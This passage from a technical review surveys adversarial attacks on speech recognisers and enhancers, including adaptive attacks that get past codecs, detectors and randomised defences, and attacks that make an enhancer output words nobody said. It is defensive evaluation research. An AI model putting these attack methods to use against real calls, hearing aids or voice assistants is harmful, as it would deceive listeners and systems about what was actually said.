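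A simplified codec that stores a single number shows how this can remove a perturbation. Its first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, its second −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and its third −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04. The codec stores 0.72 as 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.02. If a perturbation raises the value to 0.74, the codec stores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.04, so the perturbation survives. Using only the first two codebooks removes it, because both values are then stored as 0.7. An attacker who knows the codebooks can raise the value to 0.76 instead. This is closer to 1 than to 0.5, so the codec with two codebooks stores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which enlarges the change from 0.04 to 0.1.

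In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed audio through three neural codecs, with 2 to 32 codebooks, before recognition by Whisper base and Wav2Vec2. All their attacks were untargeted. When the attacker did not account for the codec, an intermediate number of codebooks often worked best, because too few degraded the speech and too many let through more of the perturbation.

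They then tried an adaptive attack that uses the identity approximation and averages over eight copies of the recording with faint random noise. The table gives Whisper's word error rates. The rate for unaltered speech without a codec was 5.3%.

| Codec | Attack that ignores the codec, limit 0.001 | Identity approximation, limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
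| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The neural codecs did better than MP3 and Opus, an older codec common in internet calls, although the MP3 files used more data. But the results in the last column are suspicious, because the adaptive attack caused fewer errors than the simpler one with all three neural codecs, even though it could change each sample five times as much. The same warning sign appeared with Hyperprior. The identity approximation assumes that the codec's output follows every small change in its input, so it gives the attacker no information about where the codec switches from one codebook entry to the next.

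Prescott and colleagues therefore built an attack around a smooth version of the codebooks. While computing the perturbation, they replaced the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries. For a value $r$ and entries $e_j$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau}}$$

In the example with $\tau = 0.1$, entry 1 in the first codebook has a weight of 42% when the value is 0.72 and 47% when it is 0.74. The real codec chooses 0.5 in both cases, but the attacker can see from the weights that raising the value brings it closer to the point where the codec switches to 1. During the attack, $\tau$ shrinks from about 1 to 0.1, so the weighted average gets closer to the codec's real choice. The researchers always measured the final error rate with the real codec.

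This attack was much more effective than the identity approximation and raised error rates substantially, especially with a small or medium number of codebooks. The advantage of a medium number largely disappeared, and in many cases the error rate now fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks grew. A defender who had chosen the number of codebooks from the first test could therefore have picked one of the more vulnerable settings.

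The danger may be greater than even this attack shows, because Prescott and colleagues used the same schedule for $\tau$ for every codec instead of adjusting it to each one. But getting a chosen sentence recognised after the audio passes through a codec may be considerably harder than causing errors, and they left that test to future work.

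## Attacks on speech enhancement models

A speech enhancer outputs sound, so an attack on it can affect people as well as machines. If an attacker controls the enhancer in a hearing aid or a phone call, the listener hears words that nobody said, and any recogniser that receives the same sound transcribes them correctly. A listener at the far end of a call can't easily check what was really said, because they never hear the unprocessed recording.

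### How much an enhancer can change

Many enhancers work on the same kind of time and frequency grid as the masking calculations, but with a complex number in each cell that gives both the level and the phase of the sound. A classical enhancer, the Wiener filter, estimates the power of the speech $P_s$ and of the noise $P_n$ in a cell and multiplies the cell by

$$G = \frac{P_s}{P_s + P_n}$$

This gain is always between 0 and 1, so the filter can only turn down sounds that are already in the recording. To make it output a new sentence, an attacker would have to add that sentence to the input at full strength, where people could hear it. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) argues that such filters are hardly expressive enough to change what speech means.

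Some neural enhancers compute the clean speech directly instead of scaling the input. *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (2026) describes generative enhancers as learning to produce sound that follows the distribution of clean speech, guided by the noisy recording. Such a model can restore a consonant that traffic noise has covered, but the same ability lets it output one that the speaker never said.

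The first attacks on models that output sound only tried to degrade that output. In *Adversarial attacks on audio source separation*, Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji (2020) attacked networks that split a recording into its sources. Noise that they describe as imperceptible greatly reduced the quality of the separation, provided they had computed it for the model under attack.

### Enhancers as a threat to privacy

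Dong, Yan and Wang (2022), in *Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement*, proposed attacking enhancers to protect people whose phones record them without their knowledge. A perturbation designed to confuse a recogniser offers little protection if the eavesdropper enhances the recording first and thereby removes it. Dong and colleagues therefore aimed at the enhancer $g$ itself. In their most effective method, they minimise

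$$\mathrm{MSE}(x^*, x) + \alpha\,\|g(x^*) - t\|_2$$

where $x$ is the noisy recording, $x^*$ the altered one, and $t$ a sound chosen as the target. The first term, the mean squared error, keeps the alteration small. The second pulls the enhanced output towards the target.

When the target was a silent clip, the attack erased most of the speech, and the word error rate reached 89.0%. The researchers also tried replacing the speech, so that an eavesdropper could receive a warning instead of the conversation. In their example, the enhancer turned a man's complaint about his insurance company into "we have to look at everything before we make any final decision", which the recogniser transcribed perfectly.

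The word error rate against the target speech averaged 33.75% across several levels of background noise. This figure seems to come from a single pair of recordings. One result was perfect, so others must have had well over a third of the words wrong. The experiment shows that replacing speech is possible, but gives little indication of how often it works.

The attacks transferred unevenly between the two enhancers in the study. Perturbations computed on MetricGAN+ raised the word error rate by 58 percentage points on that model but by only 20 on SEGAN. Perturbations computed on SEGAN raised it by 53 points on SEGAN and 42 on MetricGAN+. Dong and colleagues call the transfer weak and see an advantage in it, because a trusted enhancer could still recover the speech. Relying on this is risky, since the attacks computed on SEGAN were still largely effective on MetricGAN+.

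### Steering the output towards another recording

Makarov and colleagues carried out a much larger test of targeted attacks. The attacker has the user's noisy recording $Y$, a clean recording $S$ of the sentence they want people to hear, and full access to the enhancer $f$. They look for a perturbation that minimises the squared error over all the cells of the grid:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{q,n} \big|\,f(Y+\delta)_{q,n} - S_{q,n}\big|^2$$

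Here $q$ is the frequency and $n$ the time. When attacking a recogniser, the attacker can choose how the target words line up with the sound. This loss instead fixes every detail of the output, including the target speaker's voice and timing, so the perturbation has to achieve much more.

Two mechanisms keep the perturbation small. One is the gate that Schönherr and colleagues used on Kaldi in 2018, which scales the gradient in each cell by the room left under the hearing threshold plus a tolerance $\lambda$. The other is a budget $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation's total energy. After each step, the attack applies

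$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big\}$$

For example, if the budget is 10 and a step brings the perturbation's length to 25, the attack multiplies every cell by 0.4, which makes the whole perturbation 8 dB quieter. The budget limits the total energy that the gate distributes across the cells.

The researchers trained three enhancers on 86 hours of clean and noisy speech. All three use the same basic network and differ mainly in how they produce their output.

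The direct mapping model takes in the noisy grid and outputs the clean one. No constraint links each output cell to the same cell of the input.

The masking model multiplies each cell of the input by a complex number that it outputs for that cell. This resembles a Wiener filter, but the number's real and imaginary parts can each range from −2 to 2, so the model can shift a cell's phase and amplify it by up to $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$, or 9 dB. If the target speech has a level of 1 in some cell, the altered input must have a level of at least 0.35 there.

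The diffusion model, a version of SGMSE+, begins with the noisy recording plus extra random noise and cleans it in 25 steps. Each step approximates a small piece of the equation

$$dx_t = \big[-f(x_t, Y) + g(t)^2\, s_\theta(x_t, Y, t)\big]\,dt + g(t)\,d\bar{w}$$

In this equation, $f$ and $g$ are fixed functions, not the enhancer. The network $s_\theta$ estimates how to make the current sound $x_t$ more like clean speech, given the recording $Y$. The last term adds new random noise at every step, so the same recording gives a slightly different result each time. To attack this model, Makarov and colleagues computed exact gradients through all 25 steps, recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

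### Results for the three models

The test used 100 random pairs of recordings of similar length, with 150 optimisation steps for each pair. Five versions of Whisper transcribed every output, and the researchers averaged their word error rates against the target sentence. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the user's recording, including its background noise, with the perturbation.

| Enhancer | Tolerance above the hearing threshold | Energy budget | Word error rate against the target | Signal-to-noise ratio |
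|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | 20 dB | 10 | 20% | 12.9 dB |
| Masking | 20 dB | 10 | 23% | 12.9 dB |
| Diffusion | 20 dB | 10 | 80% | 7.9 dB |
| Direct mapping | None | 10 | 137% | 7.9 dB |
| Masking | None | 10 | 134% | 8.5 dB |
| Direct mapping | No threshold | Unlimited | 2% | −2.9 dB |
| Diffusion | No threshold | Unlimited | 47% | −11.0 dB |

With a tolerance of 20 dB, the attack put most of the target words into the output of the direct and masking models, using a perturbation with about 5% of the recording's energy. The attack mostly failed on the diffusion model, even with about three times as much perturbation energy.

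The masking model's limit on amplification barely protected it, probably because the recordings contained background noise up to about as loud as the speech. Noise puts some energy into most cells, and the mask can shape that energy into other sounds. Clean recordings with silent gaps might give an attacker less energy to shape.

The attack may usually have worked better than the average error rate of 20% suggests. The standard deviation across the pairs was 102 percentage points, which is only possible if a few outputs had enormous error rates. For example, if 99 pairs had a rate of about 10% and one had about 1,030%, the mean and standard deviation would be close to those reported. A recogniser can produce such a high rate by repeating a phrase many times. The attack failed more consistently on the diffusion model, where the mean was 80% and the standard deviation was 45 points.

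The main reservation about these results is their dependence on the tolerance. With a 10 dB tolerance, the direct model's error rate rose from 20% to 49%, and with none, the output no longer resembled the target. At the setting that works, the perturbation is allowed to be much louder than the level the masking model predicts people can't hear. Makarov and colleagues describe their perturbations as psychoacoustically masked, but report no listening test of either the altered input or the output.

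The output also sounded imperfect. The direct model's output scored 1.8 against the target recording on POLQA, an automatic measure of speech quality, compared with 4.1 when the attack had no limits. Whisper could still identify the words, but it also works as a language model and may fill in words that a person would miss.

### Does randomness protect the diffusion model?

Makarov and colleagues conclude that diffusion models with random sampling are robust "by design". Their main evidence for the role of randomness is an experiment in which the diffusion model used the same random numbers in every optimisation step and in the final test. With no limits on the perturbation, fixing the random numbers lowered the word error rate against the target from 47% to 27%, and the perturbation needed about half as much energy.

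Randomness hinders the attacker because each gradient is computed for one set of random numbers, while the finished attack has to work for another. Freezing the noise removes this problem but gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, since a real attacker wouldn't know the random numbers in advance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests the effect of this knowledge on image purifiers, with separate attacks that know the noise at the start, during the cleaning steps, or both.

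Even with frozen noise, the attack did far worse than on the direct model, where the error rate was 2%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the difference. Something else about the diffusion model, perhaps its long chain of 25 steps, makes it hard to control or hinders the optimiser. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found a similar result for the image purifier DiffPure, which kept 76% of its robustness when its noise was fixed.

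Other settings of the diffusion model complicate the picture further. All these attacks had no limits:

| Diffusion model | Word error rate against the target | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 25 steps, maximum noise level 0.5 | 47% | −11.0 dB |
| Frozen noise | 27% | −7.7 dB |
| 15 steps | 22% | −6.6 dB |
| 35 steps | 57% | −13.5 dB |
| Maximum noise level 0.3 | 69% | −15.3 dB |
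| Maximum noise level 0.7 | 28% | −11.5 dB |

More noise made the model easier to attack, which suggests that randomness is not its main protection. One possible reason is that a model starting from a noisier version of the recording has to generate more of the speech, so an attacker can push the output further from the original. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each noise level, and those models may differ in other ways.

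There is also reason to doubt that these error rates measure the model's limits, because an attacker with no restrictions could choose $\delta = S - Y$, which replaces the user's recording with the clean target speech. Any working enhancer should then output that speech almost unchanged, whatever random numbers it draws. If the two recordings are equally loud and unrelated, this perturbation has twice the energy of the user's recording, a signal-to-noise ratio of −3 dB.

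The attack on the direct model ended up at about that level and succeeded almost perfectly. On the diffusion model, the perturbation had more than 12 times the recording's energy, and nearly half of the words were still wrong. A much quieter solution almost certainly exists, but the optimiser didn't find it. As with the Hyperprior compressor, the failure of such a large perturbation is a sign of a poor attack. The same optimiser produced the 80% error rate under the stricter limits, so a better one might lower it considerably.

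An obvious improvement to the attack would be to average the gradient over several runs with different noise, as attackers do with room echoes. Averaging 16 runs per step would cut the random part of the gradient to a quarter, but would take 16 times the computation. Makarov and colleagues report no such attack. They used momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, but at their setting it averages over fewer than two steps. Averaging made little difference against AudioPure, so it might not defeat this model either. Until someone tries averaging and longer optimisation, the experiments support only the narrower claim that this diffusion model is harder to attack with this method.

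### What listeners heard

In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested their attacks on listeners. They mostly tried to make the output unintelligible, and they attacked four open enhancers: Demucs, Full-SubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet. Their limit on audibility was far stricter than Makarov and colleagues' working setting. They lowered the hearing threshold by 12 dB, or by 16 dB in the listening study, and after every step they reduced the perturbation to that level in each time-frequency cell where it was higher.

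The attack's objective was STOI, an automatic estimate of intelligibility that compares a sound with the clean speech. Squared error had worked poorly because it grows when the output is only a few milliseconds late, and because it rewarded the attack for making the enhancer leave background noise in. An attacker with a target recording doesn't have this problem, because an output with a very small squared error must sound like the target.

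Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers transcribed clips from three of the enhancers. They understood almost none of the attacked output but followed the attacked input and the normal output reasonably well. They then tried to tell altered inputs from unaltered ones and were right 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, but the paper acknowledges that a less conservative test might find it so. The attack can therefore make an enhancer's output unintelligible by adding noise that most listeners would barely notice, if at all.

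Targeted attacks looked equally successful by STOI. Some outputs scored above 0.5 against the target speech, but listening to them revealed "at most a faint robotic hint" of the target. The optimiser had found sounds that raised the STOI score without being intelligible. Makarov and colleagues' evidence is less vulnerable to this problem because they optimised squared error and measured success with Whisper, which played no part in the optimisation.

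The two studies' results are more consistent than their main claims suggest. In both, targeted attacks failed when the perturbation had to stay near or below the hearing threshold. Makarov and colleagues succeeded only after loosening this limit. Destroying speech seems to require a much smaller perturbation than replacing it with other speech, though a better attack objective might narrow the gap.

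Full-SubNet+ resisted the untargeted attack better than the other models because its gradients often grew to $10^{30}$ or more, which made the optimisation unstable. Schwarzer and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the attack that other methods could probably get around. The number of parameters did not predict robustness.

### Enhancers in front of recognisers

An attack on an enhancer can affect recognisers that the attacker knows nothing about. In Makarov and colleagues' test, five versions of Whisper transcribed most of the planted words because the enhanced audio contained them. Comparing transcripts from several recognisers, a possible defence against the sounds that mute Whisper, would not help here if they all receive the same enhanced audio. Comparing transcripts made with and without the enhancer might help, since the unprocessed recording should still contain the speaker's own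 sentence, but neither study tested this.

These attacks still depend heavily on access to the enhancer's gradients. Schwarzer and colleagues' perturbations had no harmful effect on enhancers of a different design, and perturbations computed on two versions of Demucs only slightly damaged the output of a third. A company that keeps its enhancer private is therefore much safer from these attacks than one that uses a public model unchanged.

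These attacks are also hard to carry out on live speech. Both groups computed each perturbation for a finished recording, and Schwarzer and colleagues spent about an hour on each one. When they used a single perturbation for many utterances and kept it inaudible, it did little harm. They suggest that an attacker could prepare for the fixed phrases of air traffic control or emergency calls, but nobody says a phrase exactly the same way twice, so the attacker still wouldn't have the exact recording in advance.

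They also simulated playback in a room with a known echo pattern and garbled the output of three of the four enhancers. To do so, they had to raise their limit by 6 dB, which made a slight crackling audible. Makarov and colleagues tested only direct changes to the input.

All these attacks alter the input and leave the trained enhancer unchanged. In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) instead tampered with the training data so that the trained model outputs silence when given ordinary clean speech. The attacker adds nothing to the recording, so neither an inaudibility test nor a search for perturbations in the input would reveal the attack.

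## Detecting attacks, randomising the model and training for robustness

Restoring the original speech after an attack is hard, but a defender may not need to. A voice assistant can ignore a recording it flags as suspicious. A recogniser can process the same sound a little differently each time, so that the attacker has no fixed model to target. A recogniser trained on attacked speech may also learn to transcribe it correctly.

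### Transcribing part of a recording

A recogniser normally transcribes the first half of a recording much the same way whether it receives that half alone or the whole recording. Yang, Li and colleagues found in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) that adversarial examples tend to break this consistency. DeepSpeech transcribed one ordinary recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". It transcribed an attacked recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half as "he goes cancer". The attacker had optimised the perturbation only for the complete recording. DeepSpeech also uses later sounds when it transcribes earlier ones, so cutting off the second half disturbs the perturbation's effect on the first.

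The detector compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the opening of the full transcript, and flags the recording if the word error rate between them is too high. When recordings were cut halfway, the detector's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.94 on Common Voice and 0.93 on audiobooks, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Yang and colleagues then tried attacks that took the detector into account. The most successful one added a second loss for the part of the recording before the cut, $(x+\delta)_k$, with the matching part of the target text, $t_k$:

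$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \ell((x+\delta)_k,\,t_k)\big)$$

The table gives the detector's AUC for different cuts.

| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Detector cuts at 1/2 | Detector cuts at 2/3 | Detector cuts at random, between 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The detector worked well only when it cut the recording at a point the attacker had not prepared for. Yang and colleagues concluded that random cuts were robust in all cases, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79 when the attacker prepared for three cuts instead of one. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) report in *WaveGuard* that a later attack used different cuts in its loss and fooled the detector every time, with very little extra perturbation.

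The method still works fairly well against attackers who ignore it. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tried it on newer recognisers, including Whisper, and the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. It failed completely on utterances of one or two words, which is as short as some voice commands, so they had to leave those out.

### Transcribing a processed copy

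Hussain and colleagues' own detector transcribes each recording twice, once as it arrived and once after some processing $g$. It flags the recording if the share of differing characters exceeds a threshold:

$$\mathrm{CER}\big(f(x),\, f(g(x))\big) > \tau$$

Purification uses similar processing, but with detection the user receives the transcript of the unprocessed recording. Processing that slightly degrades the speech therefore does no harm unless it causes a false alarm.

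The researchers tested five kinds of processing. Three were simple: rounding each sample to 6 bits, lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, and filtering. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of it. One reduces the recording to the energy in 80 mel bands and estimates a new waveform from those. The other, linear predictive coding, describes each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it plus a remainder $e$:

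$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The weights $a_k$ roughly describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. The method keeps them, which preserves most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another, and replaces the remainder with random noise.

Against attackers unaware of the detector, all five correctly classified 95% to 100% of recordings when the attack was targeted, even if the attacker had optimised it for simulated rooms. The figure was 83% to 92% for an untargeted universal perturbation. Such an attack garbles the transcript instead of replacing it with a different phrase, so the two transcripts differ less.

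An attacker who knows about the detector needs a perturbation that produces the target text both with and without the detector's processing. The table shows results on DeepSpeech. Perturbations made to fool only the recogniser averaged −45.3 dB relative to the speech.

| Processing | Limit on the change to a sample (16-bit scale) | Mean peak level relative to the speech | Target text after processing | Detector's AUC |
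|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 500 | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 500 | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel bands | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
| Linear prediction | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel bands | 4,000 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |
| Linear prediction | 4,000 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |

The simple methods failed against quiet perturbations. An AUC below 0.5 means the attacked recordings gave more consistent transcripts than ordinary speech did. Defeating the two rebuilding methods required a perturbation whose peak was about 15% to 18% of the speech's peak, a level people would hear clearly.

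A better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. At the limit of 500, the attack on the mel method produced the target from the *unprocessed* audio in only 34% of cases, although a peak of 81 is enough to fool DeepSpeech alone. The optimiser evidently had difficulty finding perturbations that worked on both the unprocessed and processed audio. Earlier results on rounding show how much the perturbation needed depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues needed a perturbation at −9.5 dB to get past rounding to multiples of 256, while Hussain and colleagues used a much quieter one, at −36.7 dB, to defeat a rounding method that appears to be four times coarser.

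False alarms are also a problem, because nearly all the recordings a recogniser receives are harmless. If one in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary recordings, it raises about 100 false alarms for every attack. Hussain and colleagues report high detection rates with no false alarms for two of the targeted attacks, but they tested only about 100 ordinary recordings, so the true false alarm rate could still be 2% or 3%.

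### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee. It adds different random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. For a classifier $f$, the smoothed version is

$$F(x) = \arg\max_k\; \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each sample.

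A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of copies with a given answer can't change greatly. Suppose the top answer has probability $p$ before the attack. Whatever the classifier, its probability afterwards is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the answer can't change, as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than the certified radius

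$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, and the top answer has a probability of 0.9. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, the radius is 0.0128. The radius limits the perturbation's length as a vector, which is the square root of its total energy. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over one second at 16,000 samples per second, changes each sample by $0.0128/\sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 0.0001$, or about 3 on the 16-bit scale. A perturbation half as large would leave the top answer with a probability of at least 74%.

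The radius does not grow with the length of the recording, so over ten seconds it allows a change of only about 1 per sample. Even over one second, if the speech has a root-mean-square level of 2,000, the guarantee covers only perturbations with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least about 56 dB. Targeted attacks on an unprotected recogniser typically use several hundred times as much energy as this limit allows. Greater certainty helps only slightly, since raising $p$ to 99.9% makes the radius 2.4 times as large.

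### Voting on words instead of sentences

Smoothing depends on many noisy copies of a recording giving the same transcript, which rarely happens with sentences. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts. When no transcript repeats, a majority vote is no better than picking one at random.

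They therefore voted on each word using ROVER, a program that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the output of different recognisers. It lines up the transcripts by the timing of their words and picks the most common word at each position. Suppose the speaker says "open the back door" and three noisy copies are transcribed as "open the bag door", "often the back door" and "open a back door". A vote on whole sentences would be tied, but a vote on each word gives the correct sentence.

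With noise of 0.01, the DeepSpeech2 recogniser got 27% of words wrong on unattacked audiobook speech, compared with 9.7% without noise. A majority vote over 100 transcripts left the error rate at 27%, while ROVER cut it to 20% with only 16 transcripts. Training the recogniser further on noisy speech helped more than ROVER, and combining the two brought the rate to 9%. For models that nobody can retrain, Olivier and Raj instead put a classical noise filter in front of the recogniser.

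They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 recordings. The attacker knew the defence, averaged gradients over 16 noisy copies and approximated the filter's gradient.

| Defence of DeepSpeech2 | Word error rate without an attack | Signal-to-noise ratio the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Noise of 0.01, retrained | 11% | 14 dB |
| Noise of 0.02, retrained | 14% | 8 dB |
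| Noise of 0.01, filter | 17% | 10 dB |
| Noise of 0.02, filter | 31% | 5 dB |

The attack still produced its target sentence with at most 8% of the words wrong, but it needed a louder perturbation. With noise of 0.02 and retraining, the amplitude had to be about nine times that needed against the unprotected model. The filter versions required even louder perturbations, perhaps only because a recogniser that transcribes ordinary speech poorly is also harder to push towards a chosen sentence.

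Olivier and Raj say their defence succeeds against all attacks that use inaudible distortion. They judge inaudibility by a rule of thumb that people rarely notice perturbations above 20 to 25 dB, and report no listening test. They did not run a targeted attack on their second recogniser, a transformer, because they knew of no available program for one.

Their paper also includes a guarantee for transcripts. If a noisy transcript is within a given word error rate of some sentence with probability $p$, then under any perturbation within the radius $R$ it stays that close more than half the time. This limits how far a single noisy transcript can move from that sentence, but not the errors in the final vote. Computing the guarantee for a real recording would take thousands of runs of the recogniser, so it remained theoretical.

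### Varying the numerical precision

A recogniser can also vary the numerical precision of its calculations. Of the 16-bit formats, FP16 has steps of 1/1,024 just above 1, while BF16, which covers a wider range, has steps of 1/128. The 32-bit format FP32 is far finer. Switching formats changes every intermediate result slightly. This usually has little effect on the transcript of ordinary speech, but a perturbation that only just produces the target text may stop working.

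In Precision-Varying Prediction, the recogniser picks one of these three formats at random for each recording, without retraining. Pizarro and colleagues tested it on a CTC model built on Wav2Vec2, two encoder-decoder designs and Whisper. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack and a version with psychoacoustic masking, each on 100 English recordings. They also attacked the CTC model and one encoder-decoder design in German. In these first tests, the attacker knew the model but optimised the attack for only one format.

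The table shows how often the English models trained in FP32 still produced the exact target sentence. Without the defence, they did so every time.

| Model | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | 61% | 61% |
| Encoder-decoder, recurrent | 59% | 52% |
| Encoder-decoder, transformer | 69% | 87% |
| Whisper | 56% | 77% |

Across the 12 English models, which differed in design and training format, between 34% and 88% of the attacks still worked. Some failures are unavoidable, because a random choice among three formats picks the attacker's format a third of the time. Many failed attacks also came close to their target. The CTC model's transcripts differed from the target in only 11% of words on average.

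An attacker who can repeat the sound also benefits from having several tries. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a randomised image classifier that an attacker could beat by submitting the same picture until the classifier made a mistake by chance. If an attack works half the time and each try is independent, the probability that at least one of three tries succeeds is 88%.

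The defence barely reduces accuracy for most models. Whisper's error rate on clean speech stayed at about 2.0%, though one recurrent model's rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

Pizarro and colleagues also use the formats for detection. They transcribe each recording in all three formats and average the word error rates between each pair of transcripts. If two transcripts read "open the door" and the third reads "open the store", the rates are 0, 1/3 and 1/3, which average 0.22. The detector's AUC was 0.91 to 0.98 for the CTC and recurrent models but 0.75 to 0.86 for the transformer and Whisper, on which the older temporal dependency test did better.

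Neither use of the formats withstands an attacker who knows about it. Attacks optimised for all three formats at once succeeded every time. The paper reports detection scores for these adaptive attacks only on German CTC models, where the AUC fell to 0.47 or 0.48. Optimising for all three formats hardly made the perturbation louder: the signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over short segments, fell from 19–20 dB to 17–19 dB.

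Combining the detector with DistriBlock, which measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each token, made attacks harder. Attackers still reduced detection by the strongest combination to about chance, but the signal-to-noise ratio dropped to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. Pizarro and colleagues argue that people would easily hear such noise, though this only helps if somebody is listening. The figures may also exaggerate the noise needed, because these attacks ran for 1,000 steps and the ordinary ones for 4,000.

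Earlier work on images gives further reason for caution, because results for combined classifiers can depend heavily on the attack. *EMPIR* (2020) combined classifiers of different numerical precision and reported better accuracy under four white-box attacks. For another combination, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* cut the reported accuracy from 57% to under 5% after removing calculations that had made the gradients unstable.

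### Training on attacked speech

Adversarial training tries to make the recogniser itself less sensitive to perturbations. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation allowed:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is an untargeted attack on the current model, which raises the loss for the correct transcript $y$. The outer part trains the model as usual on the perturbed audio. A targeted attack also makes the correct transcript less probable, so a model that resisted every allowed perturbation would resist targeted ones too. But training uses only the perturbations that the inner attack finds.

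Training for robustness has to compute new attacks repeatedly because the model keeps changing. With a 50-step attack, each example needs about 51 forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. In 2021, Olivier and Raj considered this especially demanding for speech recognisers, where strong attacks take much longer than on classifiers. An earlier attempt had used single-step attacks, which need less computation but give much weaker protection.

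*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four variants of adversarial training on Whisper small. After retraining, the word error rate on clean English speech rose from 4.8% to between 5.7% and 5.9%. In Mandarin, the character error rate fell from 6.3% to between 5.2% and 5.9%, probably because the retrained models were trained on the dataset's full training set, while the comparison model seems to have been trained only on its development set.

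Retraining cut the English error rate under projected gradient descent (PGD) from 61% to between 8% and 10%. But Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the original Whisper small and then tested it on the retrained versions, so the figures measure how well attacks transfer. VMI-FGSM, a method designed for better transfer, still caused error rates of 30% to 39%. An attacker with the retrained model's parameters could compute the attack on that model directly, which the paper doesn't test.

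### An attack that rebuilds the waveform

Both adversarial training and the guarantee from randomised smoothing assume that the attacker adds a small perturbation to the waveform. But two waveforms can differ greatly and still sound alike. Delaying a steady tone by a quarter of a cycle doesn't change how it sounds, but the difference between the original and delayed waveforms has 1.4 times the amplitude of the tone.

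Liao and colleagues' feature-vocoder attack uses this freedom. A self-supervised speech model $E$ (WavLM) turns the recording into a sequence of features, the attacker changes the features slightly, and a vocoder $V$, a network that generates speech from features, produces an entirely new waveform:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|$$

The attacker optimises $\delta$ for 50 steps to make the correct transcript less probable on the original Whisper small. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the features and excess energy above 6,000 Hz. The attack does not limit how much the waveform changes.

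The table gives word error rates on English speech. In the WaveGuard row, WaveGuard's processing is used to clean the audio, not to detect attacks. The last row is a vote, probably between transcripts made at different precisions. The paper calls it "PVP Vote" but doesn't explain it.

| Defence of Whisper small | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
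| Adversarial training, standard loss | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
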